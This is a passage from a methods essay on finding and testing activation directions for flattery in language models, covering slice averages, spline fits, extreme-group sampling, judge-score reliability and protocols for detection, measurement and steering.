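where pₕ is the share of cases in slice h, mₕ is that slice's average, and m is the overall average. Solving Γβ = λCβ, where C is the covariance matrix of the predictors, then gives the readout directions as the vectors β with the largest values of λ.

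The number of slices matters little as long as it is well above the number of directions sought. Zhang and colleagues report that slices with equal numbers of cases work better than slices of equal width. They also propose averaging each slice with its neighbour, which makes each average less noisy without reducing the number of slices. In their simulations, this gave more accurate estimates of the directions.

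Like LDA, the readout version needs regularization when there are more dimensions than replies. To study the path itself, a researcher can leave out C and find the main axes of variation among the slice averages. If the path is straight, the averages all lie along one axis, apart from noise. On the earlier cubic path, a second axis would account for about 10% of the variance among the averages of many narrow slices. To estimate how much variance a second axis would have from noise alone, the researcher can shuffle the scores and repeat the calculation.

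Three slices aren't always enough to detect a curve. On the cubic path, the average of the middle half falls exactly halfway between the averages of the outer quarters, so the path looks straight. Four equal slices show the curve, because the direction between the two central averages is 3 degrees from u and the direction between the top two is 33 degrees from u. We would probably start with this comparison, which needs no special software.

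Sarfati and colleagues similarly took steering directions from the differences between their number-list classifier's weight vectors for different means. A lab could do the same with five or ten bands of flattery scores. The differences between neighbouring bands would be local directions, though noisier than a single direction from all the replies.

Slice averages can hide a feature when its high and low values lead to the same score. For example, a judge might give low flattery scores to both very formal and very casual replies. Activations at the two ends of formality would then partly cancel in the slice averages, so a plot of individual replies would be more informative.

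### A fit that can bend

To check whether the relationship between projections and scores is curved, the researcher finds a direction on half of the replies and projects the other half onto it. The researcher then fits two models that predict the projections from the scores, one with a straight line and one with a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. If the spline predicts held-out projections clearly better, the projection rises faster in some parts of the scale than in others.

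However, a projection can rise in a straight line while the activations curve in other directions. The researcher should therefore also fit splines to the main axes of the slice averages, or to the largest components of the residuals from the straight-line fit. Spline fits take almost no compute, but they are limited mainly by the number of replies near the ends, where a spline can bend sharply to follow a few cases.

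De Haas simulated a simpler version of this test, comparing a straight line with a quadratic curve in samples of 20 to 120 people. He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The choice was reliable only with very large samples or strong relationships. Screening six times as many people and selecting those who covered the behavioural range as evenly as possible improved the results significantly.

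Sampling evenly across the score range suits activation work when recording activations takes a lot of resources. A thousand replies spread evenly between scores of 20 and 80 would estimate the slope of a straight-line relationship as precisely as 1,333 replies chosen at random, and would leave no gap in the scores where a curve could go undetected.

### Checks for labs with only extremes

A lab that already has a direction from extreme pairs can test it without rebuilding the dataset. The most useful check is to project replies with middling scores onto the direction and see whether the projections rise with the scores. If the original pairs came from opposed prompts, the lab can get middling replies by having the model answer ordinary questions and the judge score the answers.

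The lab should expect a weak correlation within the middle half. In the running example, it is only 0.21 even though the path is straight, and the lab would need about 175 replies for an 80% chance of detecting it. The slope is a better measure because it should be the same in the middle as across the extremes. With 200 middle replies, the estimated slope would be 0.50 with a standard error of 0.16, so a modest bend could go unnoticed. With 1,000, the standard error falls to 0.07.

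Geneticists have made a similar check in the other direction. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails* (2011) used the effects of DNA variants in the general population to predict how much more common each variant should be in very tall people than in very short people. In one Norwegian sample, the observed effect was larger than predicted for 79 of 160 variants, about half, as expected by chance. But the variants' combined effect did not match the prediction in extremely short people, so one tail can follow a different pattern even when most individual effects agree.

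When natural middle cases are hard to find, a lab can construct some. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes on sentences with yes-or-no labels for environmental, social or governance content. They built paragraphs of n sentences, k of which contained the concept, and tested whether the probe score rose with k. A linear probe's score, averaged over the paragraph, tracked k better than concept vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine, a nonlinear method.

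Averaging makes some of this result automatic. If each concept sentence raises the average by about the same amount, the paragraph's score will rise with k even if the probe only separates sentences that express the concept from those that don't. The test therefore measures how much of a paragraph concerns a topic, not how intense any sentence is. For example, mixing lavish compliments with plain sentences wouldn't produce moderate compliments. Hazenoot and colleagues leave validation against human-graded labels to future work.

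The lab should also report results on the natural distribution alongside those on the filtered data. With 500 randomly sampled replies, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect the nine-point gap in the earlier two-by-two table. The lab should choose the threshold on data separate from the test set. Hazenoot and colleagues found that choosing it on the test set would have raised their concept vectors' accuracy by 1.3 points on average and 3.8 at most.

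Recomputing the direction at several cutoffs is almost free if the activations exist. A lab that saved only the outer quarters can at least compare them with the outer tenths. Noise will make the directions differ, so the lab needs to split its replies into random halves and calculate

adjusted cosine = cosine between cutoffs / √(agreement at cutoff 1 × agreement at cutoff 2)

Each agreement is the cosine between directions from the two halves at the same cutoff, and the numerator is the cosine between directions from different halves at different cutoffs. Suppose agreement is 0.95 at both cutoffs and the cosine between cutoffs is 0.936. The adjusted cosine is then 0.936 / 0.95 = 0.985, so the underlying directions are about 10 degrees apart. The adjustment becomes unstable when agreement is low, and a high cosine doesn't prove that the path is straight.

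Prompt wording needs a similar check, since Noël found that it could change a direction far more than the choice of tasks did. Hazenoot and colleagues also found that concept vectors depended on the instruction placed around each sentence. On governance, they compared the linear probe with the leading concept vector in 21 combinations of model and instruction, and the probe was more accurate in 20. That result is much more convincing than a comparison with one instruction. Each wording requires one extra pass through the model, and the wordings a lab thinks of may still be too similar.

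Finally, a classifier using only the words can show whether the extremes differ in obvious ways. In the same study, logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies was 88% accurate on environmental content, compared with 95% for the best linear probe. On governance, both were about 86% accurate, so the probe's accuracy there is little evidence that the activations contain anything beyond vocabulary.

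### Are middle scores too unreliable to use?

Dropping the replies with middle scores is a poor way to handle noisy scores. In a regression, an error of 7 points near the middle changes a reply's weight only slightly, whereas a median split might give the reply the opposite label.

The better solution is to improve the scores. De Haas calculates that a study able to detect a true correlation of 0.3 with 97 people would need 201 if the combined reliability of its two measures (the square root of the product of their reliabilities) were 0.7. Averaging several judges' scores, as described earlier, would improve reliability across the whole scale.

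A lab can test whether scores in the middle of the range are noisier by scoring each reply three times and grouping the replies into bands by the first score. Within each band, the standard deviation of the differences between the second and third scores, divided by √2, estimates the noise in one score. If the noise is much greater in the middle, the lab can give those replies less weight in the regression instead of removing them.

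One of de Haas's examples shows that reliably separating two classes doesn't guarantee reliably measuring degrees. All 36 people in a study of a face illusion experienced it in both odd and even trials, but the sizes of the effect in the two sets of trials correlated at only 0.20. A judge could likewise recognize every flattering reply and still rank them inconsistently by how flattering they are. In that case, the honest option is to report a two-class probe and make no claim about degrees.

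### Rare behaviours and pilot studies

Some behaviours, such as deception, may be absent from nearly every ordinary reply. Most scores are then zero, with a thin tail of higher values, so dividing them into quarters or tenths means little. Researchers might face a similar problem when comparing nonsmokers with heavy smokers, a case discussed by Preacher and colleagues, who suggest that methods for counts, such as Poisson regression, would often be more appropriate.

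For rare behaviours, a lab can reasonably keep every positive case and a random sample of the cases scored zero. It should also keep every mild case, since there will be few of them, and record the selection probabilities. If no natural mild cases exist, researchers can write some to test whether the direction responds to degree, although the results may not apply to spontaneous behaviour. If the behaviour has only two states, extreme-group sampling leaves out no intermediate cases.

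Balanced tests are especially misleading here. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of replies, and a probe catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. 99% of its flags would be correct in a balanced test set, but only 45% would be correct in ordinary use.

The case for extreme groups is strongest in pilot work. Preacher and colleagues accept that a researcher may only need to know whether a relationship exists and its direction. They also warn that inflated effects can create false expectations for the main study. For example, if a pilot on the top and bottom quarters gives a correlation of 0.62, a researcher might plan a full-range study with 18 cases to get 80% power. If the true correlation is 0.50, the study needs 29 cases, and 18 would give only about 57% power.

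This matters most when people have to label the main dataset. If a pilot study already has 10,000 judge scores, discarding half of them gains little, even when the goal is only to detect a signal.

### A protocol for each aim

**Detection.** To find out whether a model's activations contain any linear signal for flattery:

1. Use all the scored replies if their activations are available. Otherwise, take the outer quarters and add some middle replies if possible.
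2. Fit the direction on one part of the data and test it on another, keeping replies to the same question together.
3. Repeat the analysis with shuffled scores and with a classifier that sees only the words.
4. Report the sign of the relationship and the cutoff. If the sample excludes the middle, don't present its accuracy or correlation as a full-range result.

**Measurement.** To track how flattering each reply is:

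1. Sample the full range, or oversample the tails with known probabilities, and score at least some replies with several judges.
2. Regress the score on the activations, using weights if the sampling was uneven.
3. On held-out replies, check that projections rise across at least four slices, and use a spline to look for bends.
4. Report the slope, correlation, accuracy and calibration on the natural distribution, with results for the middle half shown separately.
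5. Repeat the process with different prompts and scoring instructions.

**Steering.** Researchers who want to change how flattering a model's replies are should regress activations on the flattery score and express α as the intended change in points. To compare vectors from different cutoffs, they should rescale the vectors to the same length and tune α separately for each on held-out prompts. They should measure the change from the unsteered model, along with coherence and any other traits that might change.

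A steering test should also cover several strengths and check individual replies as well as the average. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) studied how the strength of inferences such as "some" implying "not all" varies across 121 word pairs. Adding a vector at one fixed strength moved the representations in all four models towards the stronger inference, but it destroyed the original order of the word pairs, with rank correlations to the unsteered results between −0.02 and 0.05. When Cho used different strengths for five grades of word pair, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.39.

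Some of that order probably came from the grades themselves, and Cho compared representations rather than generated text. Still, a rise in the average can hide the loss of graded differences. If the goal is moderate flattery, the lab should check that most steered replies score near the target, since a mixture of plain and lavish replies could have the same average.
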